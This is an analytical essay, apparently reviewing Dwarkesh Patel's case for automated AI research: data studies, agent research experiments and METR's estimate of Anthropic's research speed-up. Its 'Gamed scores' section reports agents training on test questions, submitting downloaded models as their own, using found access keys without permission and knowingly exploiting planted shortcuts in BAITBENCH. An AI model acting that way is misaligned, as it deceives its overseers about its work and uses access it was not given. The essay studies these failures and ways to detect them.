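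Researchers' work in those years is a better guide to how obvious the idea was. According to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), after 2015 they mostly modified attention or applied it to new tasks. Several groups tried to replace recurrence with convolution, which needs more steps to connect words that are further apart. In 2016 Łukasz Kaiser, who became one of the transformer's eight inventors, co-wrote "Can Active Memory Replace Attention?". He was looking for an alternative to attention, which became the transformer's main mechanism.

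It is therefore hard to attribute the delay to a lack of persistence. Capable people were working on the right problem, often with the right tools, and most of them kept recurrence or replaced it with something else. Jakob Uszkoreit, Parikh's co-author in 2016, proposed building a translator on attention alone. Persistence became important after that. Vaswani and colleagues credit Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants", and Kaiser and Aidan Gomez with rebuilding the team's software and greatly accelerating the research. AI agents could now do much of this testing and programming, and would probably have shortened the project.

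AI systems might also have helped with the earlier step by trying an approach that people avoided, as OpenAI's model did on the unit distance problem. Few researchers in 2015 would have risked a year's work on translation without recurrence, but an AI system could have tried it as easily as any other idea. The search-and-match discovery that Patel describes would also have been useful, because residual connections came from image recognition and attention came from translation. The transformer therefore supports his claim that AI research rewards wide knowledge and a willingness to try unlikely combinations, but it is weaker evidence that people had overlooked an easy gain.

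Current models were trained on the transformer paper and thousands of explanations of it, so asking one to invent the transformer would not settle whether it could have been invented earlier. A fair experiment would train a model only on text written before the middle of 2015 and give it the computing power of the time. Patel's general-relativity test rests on the same idea, but here a small version of the answer takes few resources to check. The experimenters would also have to count every other design the model recommended with equal confidence.

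### Other inventions

Douglas chose the transformer as an example knowing that it is one of the most successful ideas in the history of AI. To find out whether AI research is full of similar opportunities, one would need to look at inventions chosen in some other way, including failures.

Residual connections fit Douglas's argument well. They require almost no theory and are trivial to program, and a patient search through ways of connecting layers could have found them before December 2015.

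Reinforcement learning on language models is a weaker example of an invention that could have come earlier. Douglas told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that it had "finally worked", with conclusive results only in mathematics and competitive programming. The basic recipe is simple, but earlier models failed too often on hard problems to learn much from it. In hindsight, an invention that had to wait for other advances in the field can look as overdue as one that did not.

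Attempts to replace the transformer test more directly whether the easy gains continued. Researchers have had a strong incentive to find a better design since 2017, and they have published many candidates. Several, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, roughly matched the transformer without substantially surpassing it. This suggests that good designs are less rare than the transformer's fame implies, but that another improvement as large as the transformer was is much harder to find, at least among designs that people know how to describe.

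In September 2026, Patel discussed the remaining opportunities with three researchers, including Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese summary of the conversation, Millidge thinks people underrate mid-training, the stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Developers train the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning data at this stage, which he estimates brings it about 80 per cent of the way to the final result. If he is right, much of the recent gain came from work on data, which automated researchers could continue by trial and error without inventing another transformer.

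John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, stressed that although a model can write far more code than a person, it doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive, because its judgement is weaker and it can't check its own work well enough. The searcher in 2015 would have had the same difficulty whenever it couldn't tell whether a poor score came from a bad idea or from a good idea that was badly tuned.

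Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten, asked how far the combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. He compared AI progress to Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which looks smooth but depended on many separate breakthroughs. If AI needs a fundamentally different design to keep improving, and current systems cannot invent one, progress could stall. This worry is reasonable because people have tried to replace the transformer and have not found such a design either.

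The three researchers still expected fast progress. According to 张, they all found it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years. Schulman thought that in three to four years AI might surpass the best human experts at all work done on a computer, which is close to Patel's forecast.

O'Neill also distinguished research with a measurable goal from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. His example of open-ended science is Alec Radford's decision at OpenAI to train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text, at a time when DeepMind hoped to reach general intelligence through games. The transformer came from research with a measurable goal. Its inventors wanted better and faster translation and could score every attempt, so a tireless searcher with the same goal might well have found it first. But searching for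 higher BLEU scores would never have led to Radford's decision, which contributed as much as the transformer to today's language models.

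## Held-out loss and the study of training data

Radford's decision also gave researchers a more general score than BLEU. BLEU needs a human translation to compare with, but anyone can score a model's predictions on any text it has not seen, usually by held-out loss. Patel's fourth premise, that AI research has good verifiable proxies, depends more on held-out loss than on any other measure.

### What held-out loss measures

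Before each token in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the actual next token had a probability of *p*, the model's loss on it is −ln *p*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Held-out loss is the average loss per token on a text that the developers kept out of the training data.

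If the text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, the losses are 1.39 and 0.69, and the held-out loss is their average, 1.04. Since *e*<sup>1.04</sup> is about 2.8, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

A model can't lower its average loss by being overconfident. Suppose that "coffee" follows a certain phrase three times out of four and "tea" follows it the rest of the time. A model that predicts exactly those frequencies has an average loss of 0.56. One that gives "coffee" 99 per cent and "tea" 1 per cent has an average loss of 1.16, because its loss on each "tea" is so high. A model can do better on new text only by capturing more of what determines the next word, which can require grammar, facts or arithmetic.

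Pre-training adjusts a model's weights to lower this same average on the training text, which explains why Patel calls held-out loss the basis of progress in pre-training. Held-out loss measures how well the model does the task it was trained for on new text, without a human judge. The loss also falls gradually, even in models far too small to be useful.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks AI research is easier for AI than mathematics in one respect. In an August interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, he told Patel that mathematicians often can't tell whether they are close to a proof, whereas someone trying to reach a given loss twice as fast can see when they are halfway there. Improvements in machine learning also tend to compound. If 20 changes each make training 3.5 per cent faster and don't interfere with one another, together they double its speed.

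### Three broader measures

Patel's other measures are supposed to capture general ability, whatever method a company used to produce it.

Measuring how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game would test whether it can learn from a little experience, the ability Patel found missing in 2025. The result would mean less if the developer had trained the model on thousands of similar games, since a new platform game has a lot in common with older ones. Unlike most jobs, games also have a score. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, by next year. His median date for full automation is still 2040.

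An AI that derived general relativity from texts written before 1700 would have done the kind of work that Ord sees very little evidence of. It would have had to invent the geometry of curved spaces and work without any later measurements. But a failure would show very little, because far too little text survives from before 1700 to train a current model. The test also cannot rank two models that both fail, and a single modern footnote in an edition of Newton could invalidate it by revealing later knowledge.

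Counting the open mathematical problems that AI solves has the advantage that there are no existing answers to leak into the training data, and Lean can check the proofs. However, Patel's example of GPT-6, which can solve a famous problem but can't replace his video editor, shows that the count can rise a long way without general ability.

A small experimental model would score zero on the physics and mathematics tests, so these can't help a company choose among 200 training recipes. Researchers could scale down the video game test, and Patel suggested to Greenblatt that an AI could practise research by training small models that keep improving as they replay a game. For most everyday experiments, though, Patel has to rely on held-out loss as the measure.

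### Patel and Han's data study

Patel conceded to Farrens that better data is a big part of AI progress. This could be a serious problem for his forecast, because if the data has to come from doctors, lawyers and accountants, an AI can't produce it alone, however good it is at machine learning. His answer relies on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study he did with Princeton student Jerry Han.

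For each year from 2019 to 2025 (Patel said 2026 in the conversation), the researchers chose one published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes, which cover the network's design and training settings, run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The text collections start with OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered a scrape of the whole internet with a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

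Patel and Han trained a small model on all 49 combinations and measured how results changed with computing power. They expressed each improvement as the factor by which it reduced the computing power needed to reach the same score. If training on the 2019 data takes 12 times as much computing power as training on the 2025 data, the gain from data is 12. Patel estimated that the GPUs cost between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000.

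| | Better data | Better model recipes | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain per year | 1.51 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| Gain from 2019 to 2025 | 12.0 | 3.7 | About 15 |

The last figure is the yearly gain of 1.57 compounded over six years. If the two kinds of gain had multiplied, it would have been about 44. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores at one budget. However, the best data and the best recipe together saved only slightly more computing power than the best data alone.

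Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and that a few changes whose benefits grow with scale may account for much of the rest. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because better data had made models good enough to earn some reward.

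### What the study implies for automation

Patel infers that AI could make improvements of this kind. Machine learning researchers with no special knowledge of medicine or law built the better collections. They wrote filters, trained models on the results, and kept the filters that helped. Greenblatt made a similar point to Patel and Han, who accept that automated researchers could greatly speed up this work.

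This is a reasonable inference about filtering, but the study covers little else. Most of its collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It did not test text written by experts, so it can't show that AI companies have gained little from paying them. It also did not test methods for generating synthetic data, although Patel named synthetic data to Farrens as one of the main improvements. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the worry that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

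The study's models were also tiny. The largest budget was 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3 used in 2020. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity and need carefully chosen text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. The study's combined gain, a factor of 1.57 a year, is also far below a common estimate of 3 a year for pre-training as a whole. Over six years, the study's figure compounds to 15 and the common estimate to about 730, so most of the progress the study is meant to explain may come from things that don't show up in small models.

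The study also shows a weakness of held-out loss. Patel and Han used it to choose the best model size for each collection of text, but they could not use it to compare the collections. A model trained on news articles will predict other news articles well and computer code badly, so the ranking would depend on which text they held out. They compared the collections on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, mostly multiple-choice questions, although the results were noisier. The two kinds of measure sometimes disagreed. At the largest budget, a recipe called NeoX scored below GPT-2 on the benchmarks but had better held-out loss on a collection of educational web pages.

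Held-out loss is therefore an excellent guide when researchers change the model and keep the data fixed, but it is much less reliable when they change the data. Most of the gain in Patel and Han's experiments came from changing the data.

### Checking a proof and checking a training run

Once Lean has accepted a proof, anyone who reruns the check will get the same answer, and the theorem will still hold for larger numbers. A training result, by contrast, may change when the experiment is rerun and may not hold at larger scales.

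The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much care even a simple result takes. In this public competition, entrants try to train a small language model to a held-out loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026) treats it as a small version of pre-training research. Two runs of the same program differ because each starts from random weights. According to *Prime Agent* (2026), the organisers of a version that counts training steps instead of time therefore verify each record by averaging eight runs, which reduces the random variation by a factor of about 2.8. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI models, reports that a baseline program had been accepted on the leaderboard at 3,250 steps but passed the company's own stricter check only at 3,290.

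Noise is a bigger problem for AI agents than for people, because agents try so many things. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 changes that have no effect. The best of them will typically look better than the original by more than three times the normal variation between runs, and an agent that relies on that result will keep the change. In one run of autoresearch, a program in which an agent improves a small model overnight, the agent kept a change in the random seed from 42 to 137 as an improvement. Rerunning the winner with several new seeds would expose most such flukes, but takes more compute. In mathematics, making more attempts at a proof doesn't make Lean any more likely to accept a wrong one.

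A real improvement may also disappear in a larger model. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that choose training text. The agents could pick about 2.6 per cent of a collection of 553 million documents, and after each attempt they saw how well a 125-million-parameter model did when trained on a sample of their choice. In one search the agents tried to lower held-out loss, and in another they tried to raise the average score on 22 standard tests. Meng and colleagues then trained larger models on text chosen by the best program from each search. The table shows the held-out loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better).

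| Parameters | Random choice of text | Program chosen for low loss | Program chosen for test scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

The program chosen for low loss beat random choice by about 0.1 per cent at the model size where the agents had developed it. This advantage disappeared by 897 million parameters. At 1.3 billion, random choice had the lowest loss. The program chosen for test scores did best on the 22 tests at that size, but its lead was not statistically significant. The agents' programs still did better than the three human-designed filters that Meng and colleagues tried. Those filters gave a higher loss than random choice at every size, probably because the makers of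 the data collection had already filtered it well.

Some improvements found in small experiments do carry over to large models. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, and the Chinese company Moonshot later used it to train Kimi K2, a very large model. But a company has to pay for bigger runs to learn which of its small successes will carry over.

### AI agents as machine learning researchers

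Several groups have let AI agents do this sort of research and measured the results. On the speedrun, people had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds, making it 28 times faster, when an AI system called Aster brought it down to 95.2 seconds. *Aster* (2026) lists two earlier AI contributions of 0.9 and 1.3 per cent. These AI contributions were small improvements to a program that people had already refined heavily.

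The agents soon did better. In the spring, Prime Intellect let two of them work for two weeks on the version that counts steps. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that they made about 10,000 training runs and that the better agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. Each run took about 1.4 GPU-hours, which is little enough compute for the kind of persistent search that worked in mathematics. But the 60-step lead is not much larger than the 40-step difference between the two checks of the baseline program.

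A later comparison of 18 models, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, gives clearer evidence. From the baseline of 3,290 steps, GPT-5.5 got down to 3,234 and Claude Fable 5 to 2,726. The best record claimed by then was 2,600, so Fable 5 had covered 82 per cent of the distance to it and GPT-5.5 only 8 per cent.

The agents mostly adjust ideas that people have already had. *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the company Intology, found that coding agents recovered only 9.3 per cent of the progress that people had made on the same problems. The agents used most of their computing power to tune settings and rarely tried new algorithms. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) found the same pattern in agents that choose training data. They matched strong published methods within ten attempts but mostly varied one approach. When the researchers required the agents to adapt a published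 method in each attempt, one put together a policy that beat strong published methods with a tenth of the data.

Tuning can still be valuable. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a ten-and-a-half-hour session in which its agent lowered the held-out loss of a small model by 2.82 per cent. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments. The agent also found that skilled people had left one part of the model without regularization (a restraint on the size of the weights) for months. Together the changes cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Fortune (2026) reports the objection that companies have automated such searches for years, under the name AutoML. Those systems mostly chose their changes at random or by imitating evolution,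 whereas an agent can read papers and form hypotheses.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, is a harder test because no single loss measures success at it. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a small model on a chosen benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions the models' developers had released.

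By October, a team of agents had trained a model to score about as well on tests as its developer's official version. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and a raw four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents chose the data, wrote the training programs and decided what to try next, without research advice from people. After 104 hours and about $12,000, they had raised the model's average on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the official version. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, their version scored 48.2 and the official version 47.9.

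The agents in *Athanor* had over 300 times as many GPU-hours as those in *PostTrainBench*, so better models explain only part of the improvement since March. They also had public training data, much of which other people had generated with stronger models. Whether their model beats the official one depends on the evaluation settings. Under the settings the agents used, their model averaged 66.1 and the official one 66.4. The agents' model scored higher when Zhou and colleagues allowed longer answers and used the same sampling settings for every model. The two models are probably about equally good, which is still a remarkable result for four days' work.

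The agents reached that result by combining known methods, and within an hour all four chose the same public collection of reasoning examples. They caught problems with the format and difficulty of their data but rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve a model in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science at once by changing only the training data and a few settings. The agents saw scores on one set of tests over five rounds, and Wang and colleagues graded the models on another set. The best system gained 2.3 points on average, with the largest gain in medicine. The mathematics scores of its best models usually fell, by more than four points on two of the three base models. In seven of nine cases, the visible scores peaked before the last round, so the agents often made a model worse by continuing.

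### Gamed scores

The agents in *PostTrainBench* sometimes cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Sholto Douglas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that models find ways round even simple software tests, for instance by searching cached files to learn what the test checks.

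*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when a shortcut is available but unnecessary. In one of its three tasks, an agent has to predict a number from 50 measurements. Each row of data comes from a source, such as an individual user, and the same sources appear in both the training data and the public test. An agent can learn the real pattern, or it can get a much better public score by looking up each source's earlier results. The lookup fails on hidden data from new sources.

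Two other AI models, acting as judges, classified 57.1 per cent of runs across seven AI models as cheating. The rate was 82.5 per cent on the task with repeated users. A written warning against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent, and most of the models usually showed in their working that they had recognised the problem. These results show that an agent can recognise that a score is misleading and pursue it anyway. They are not an estimate of how often current agents cheat in real research, because Prasad and colleagues planted the shortcuts and used older models than Zhou and colleagues did.

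The same experiment shows that hidden data can catch this cheating. On the two tasks that involved predicting a number, every run that the judges classified as cheating did worse on the hidden data, usually by a wide margin. Zhou and colleagues also used hidden data, removed test questions from the training data, and prevented the agents from changing the evaluation program. A mathematician with a Lean proof doesn't need these precautions. A company that repeatedly chooses between models by their scores on a hidden test also gradually selects for luck on that test, and eventually needs a new one.

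### Wu's objection

Wu objected that defining a measure nobody can game is most of the work of building AGI. Wu also wrote that developers do much of that work when they build data and training environments, and that mistakes made there take a lot of work to fix later.

The experiments support her on how much the choice of measure matters. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the weakest of the three systems lowered its models' scores by an average of 0.3 points. But if each change is expressed as a percentage of the starting score, the average is a gain of 2.9 per cent, because large percentage gains from low starting points outweigh the losses. An agent told to maximise one of these averages could therefore lower the other. Someone has to decide how much a point in medicine is worth compared with a point in mathematics, since this can't be determined by training models.

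Patel's best reply is that real improvements show up on many measures at once. The result in *Athanor* supports this, because the agents' gains carried over to tests they had never seen. Zhou and colleagues had to choose and guard the tests, but that was little work compared with the 500 training and other jobs the agents then ran. Wu's "most of the game" is too strong for pre-training and for abilities that already have decent tests.

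Her argument is stronger for abilities that nobody can yet measure well. Patel's reply relies on a study of web text for pre-training, but he and Han acknowledge that a large part of the gains over the past two years came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results can be reliably checked, and these are hard to build for work such as podcast editing.

Patel had raised a related difficulty in August, when he told Greenblatt that AI might find it much harder to come up with scaling laws than to lower the loss of a small model. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as it gets larger and sees more data, and the value of such an idea only becomes clear after a much longer and more expensive series of experiments. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling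 laws quickly. He thought AI was more likely to be short of practical judgement about experiments, which it could partly acquire by training thousands of small models. The speedrun results make this kind of practice look promising, but an idea that is easy to explain can still be hard to think of, as Ord's example of Euclid shows.

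## METR's measurement of research speed at Anthropic

Experiments such as the speedrun test AI agents on one small research problem, so they can't show how much faster a whole company improves its models when its researchers use such agents every day. Patel opens his essay with three pieces of evidence on this larger question. The main one is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, eight days before his essay. The other two are figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released about themselves.

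### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

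METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any information that was not public. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Outsiders can examine the analysis of benchmark scores, but they must trust METR for much of the rest.

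Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its staff nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to put it together. Even the full version might not settle the matter.

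There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that member's work. However, METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR had access to, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

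### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

METR's public analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. A plain average would not work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks and replace the old ones when they become too easy. The Epoch index instead assigns a capability *C* to each model and a difficulty *D* to each benchmark, and looks for the values that best fit all the known results. In a simplified form, the model's expected score is

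score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Models one, two and three units more capable should score 73, 88 and 95 per cent. A rise from 50 to 73 per cent is therefore the same gain in capability as a rise from 88 to 95. Two models that took different tests can still be compared through other models that took both tests.

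Anthropic's index and Epoch's measure slightly different things. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's contains more coding and tasks for agents, while progress at the top of Epoch's depends more on mathematics.

To measure the rate of progress, analysts plot each model's index score against its date, then fit one straight line to the models before a breakpoint and another to those after it. Each line's slope is the number of points gained per year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an early example from Anthropic. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, so a year at the new pace brings as many points as 1.86 years did before. This does not mean that the models are 1.86 times as capable. It also does not mean that the pace will keep rising, because a straight line describes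 a constant pace.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of breakpoint. When Anthropic moved it one model later, to Opus 4.6, the slope rose by a factor of about 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about eight points higher, so one unusually strong model largely determined the new slope.

METR could include later models, some of which Anthropic had not released. It dated them by the day they became available to most of the company's employees. In its main analysis, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were available.

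The internal models also make it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump after which progress returned to its normal pace, which would be a plausible reading of the public models alone. A jump combined with a lasting speedup is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

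### How uncertain the doubling is

METR based its conclusion on all the evidence, including the index. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 |
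| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 per cent interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, a new model that solves several of them has advanced less than its score suggests, and some of the acceleration disappears.

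This problem gets worse as models approach perfect scores, which they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks. Under the simplified formula, an improvement from 98 to 99 per cent counts about 18 times as much as one from 50 to 51. A few badly marked questions can therefore greatly change a strong model's estimated capability. METR's staff returned to this problem two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of public models whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

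Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the later growth would not be real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so including competitors' models distorts the comparison. The higher estimate would still hold under the second explanation, but the public data do not show which explanation is right.

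The earlier pace is uncertain too. Anthropic went through a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and a slow baseline makes any later speedup look larger. In Anthropic's example, if the normal pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15.5, the later pace of 28.8 would have been 1.6 times as fast.

These differences matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said it might meet the threshold very soon. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed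 with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, AI would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

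METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, which rules out one explanation other than AI. But it thinks other non-AI causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed, and quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

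In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may have come from getting large-scale reinforcement learning to work later than OpenAI did, rather than from AI assistance. OpenAI's pace of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original pace, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

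Epoch AI's analysis supports the first half of this account. It compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example.

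This explanation works well for late 2025, when METR also sees other causes at work, but it is harder to judge for October 2026. Anthropic's year of sustained high pace doesn't count against it, since OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024. METR therefore needs more detailed evidence to show that AI is now the main cause, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. This makes the 80 per cent figure the hardest one in the assessment for outsiders to check. It is also the figure Patel's argument most depends on, because a doubling that came from a better training method would show nothing about AI's ability to do research.

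### Patel's one-sentence summary

Patel's summary, that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks has doubled in a year and that AI is probably the main cause, is accurate but incomplete. It is more precise than some news coverage. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year, without mentioning that the finding covers only well-specified tasks.

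However, Patel hedges only the cause of the acceleration. He states the doubling as fact, without mentioning METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the estimate of 1.4, the disagreement within the team, or the redactions. These omissions matter because he presents the finding as evidence that AI is "dramatically" speeding up progress, which would be fair if the speed had tripled but hardly if it had risen by 30 per cent.

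Patel also leaves out METR's view, reported in Bot Mutiny, that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon. In October 2026, then, AI was mostly helping people do research. This is compatible with Patel's forecast that AI will match the best researchers within a couple of years, but a reader of his summary could easily think that the automation of AI research was further along.

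### What OpenAI and Anthropic counted

OpenAI's figure, a sevenfold rise over the summer to more than $7,000 a day of coding agents, measures an input, which could rise without any more research getting done. A new model may cost more for the same task, or a researcher may run ten agents on one problem and keep a single answer. The figure also covers only the tenth of researchers who use agents most. If the rest used none, the average for all researchers would be about $700 a day.

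Still, $7,000 a day comes to about $1.75 million over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI could sell that computing power to customers, so it probably would not let its staff use so much of it unless it found the agents' work valuable. But the spending does not show how much faster agents make the research.

Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is the share of research and development work that Claude led in August. The figure depends heavily on the meaning of "leads", which Patel keeps in quotation marks. If a person chooses the goal, Claude does the work and the person approves the result, either could count as the leader. The figure also depends on whether one measures work by the number of tasks, the hours spent or the importance of the results.

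Even with a clear definition, the share of tasks Claude leads can rise while people do as much as before. Suppose Anthropic's staff lead 100 tasks a week and Claude takes on another 36 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude then leads 26 per cent of the tasks without replacing anyone's work, and research speeds up only to the extent that the extra tasks are useful.

If Claude had instead taken over 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work without using any of people's time, people would have finished the rest in 74 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. To explain a doubling, AI would also have to help a great deal with the work that people still lead, or add a lot of valuable work to the total.

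The dates suggest that AI helped with human-led work before it led much work itself. The faster pace that METR measured began in October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1 per cent of the work the following February. Either AI was already speeding up research by assisting people, or something else caused the early part of the acceleration. METR's main analysis also fits a single slope to the whole year, during which the share of work led by Claude rose more than 26-fold. Research output evidently does not rise in proportion to that share.

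### From AI use to research output

Davidson describes three steps by which AI models lead to better ones. More capable models supply more research labour, that labour combines with computing power for experiments to give the total research effort, and this effort produces better models. OpenAI's spending and Claude's share of the work belong to the first step, while METR's index measures the result of the third.

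A large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job, but calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A simple version of the calculation treats research as the square root of the product of code and all other work, so eight times the code with the other work unchanged gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Others at METR disagree with him.

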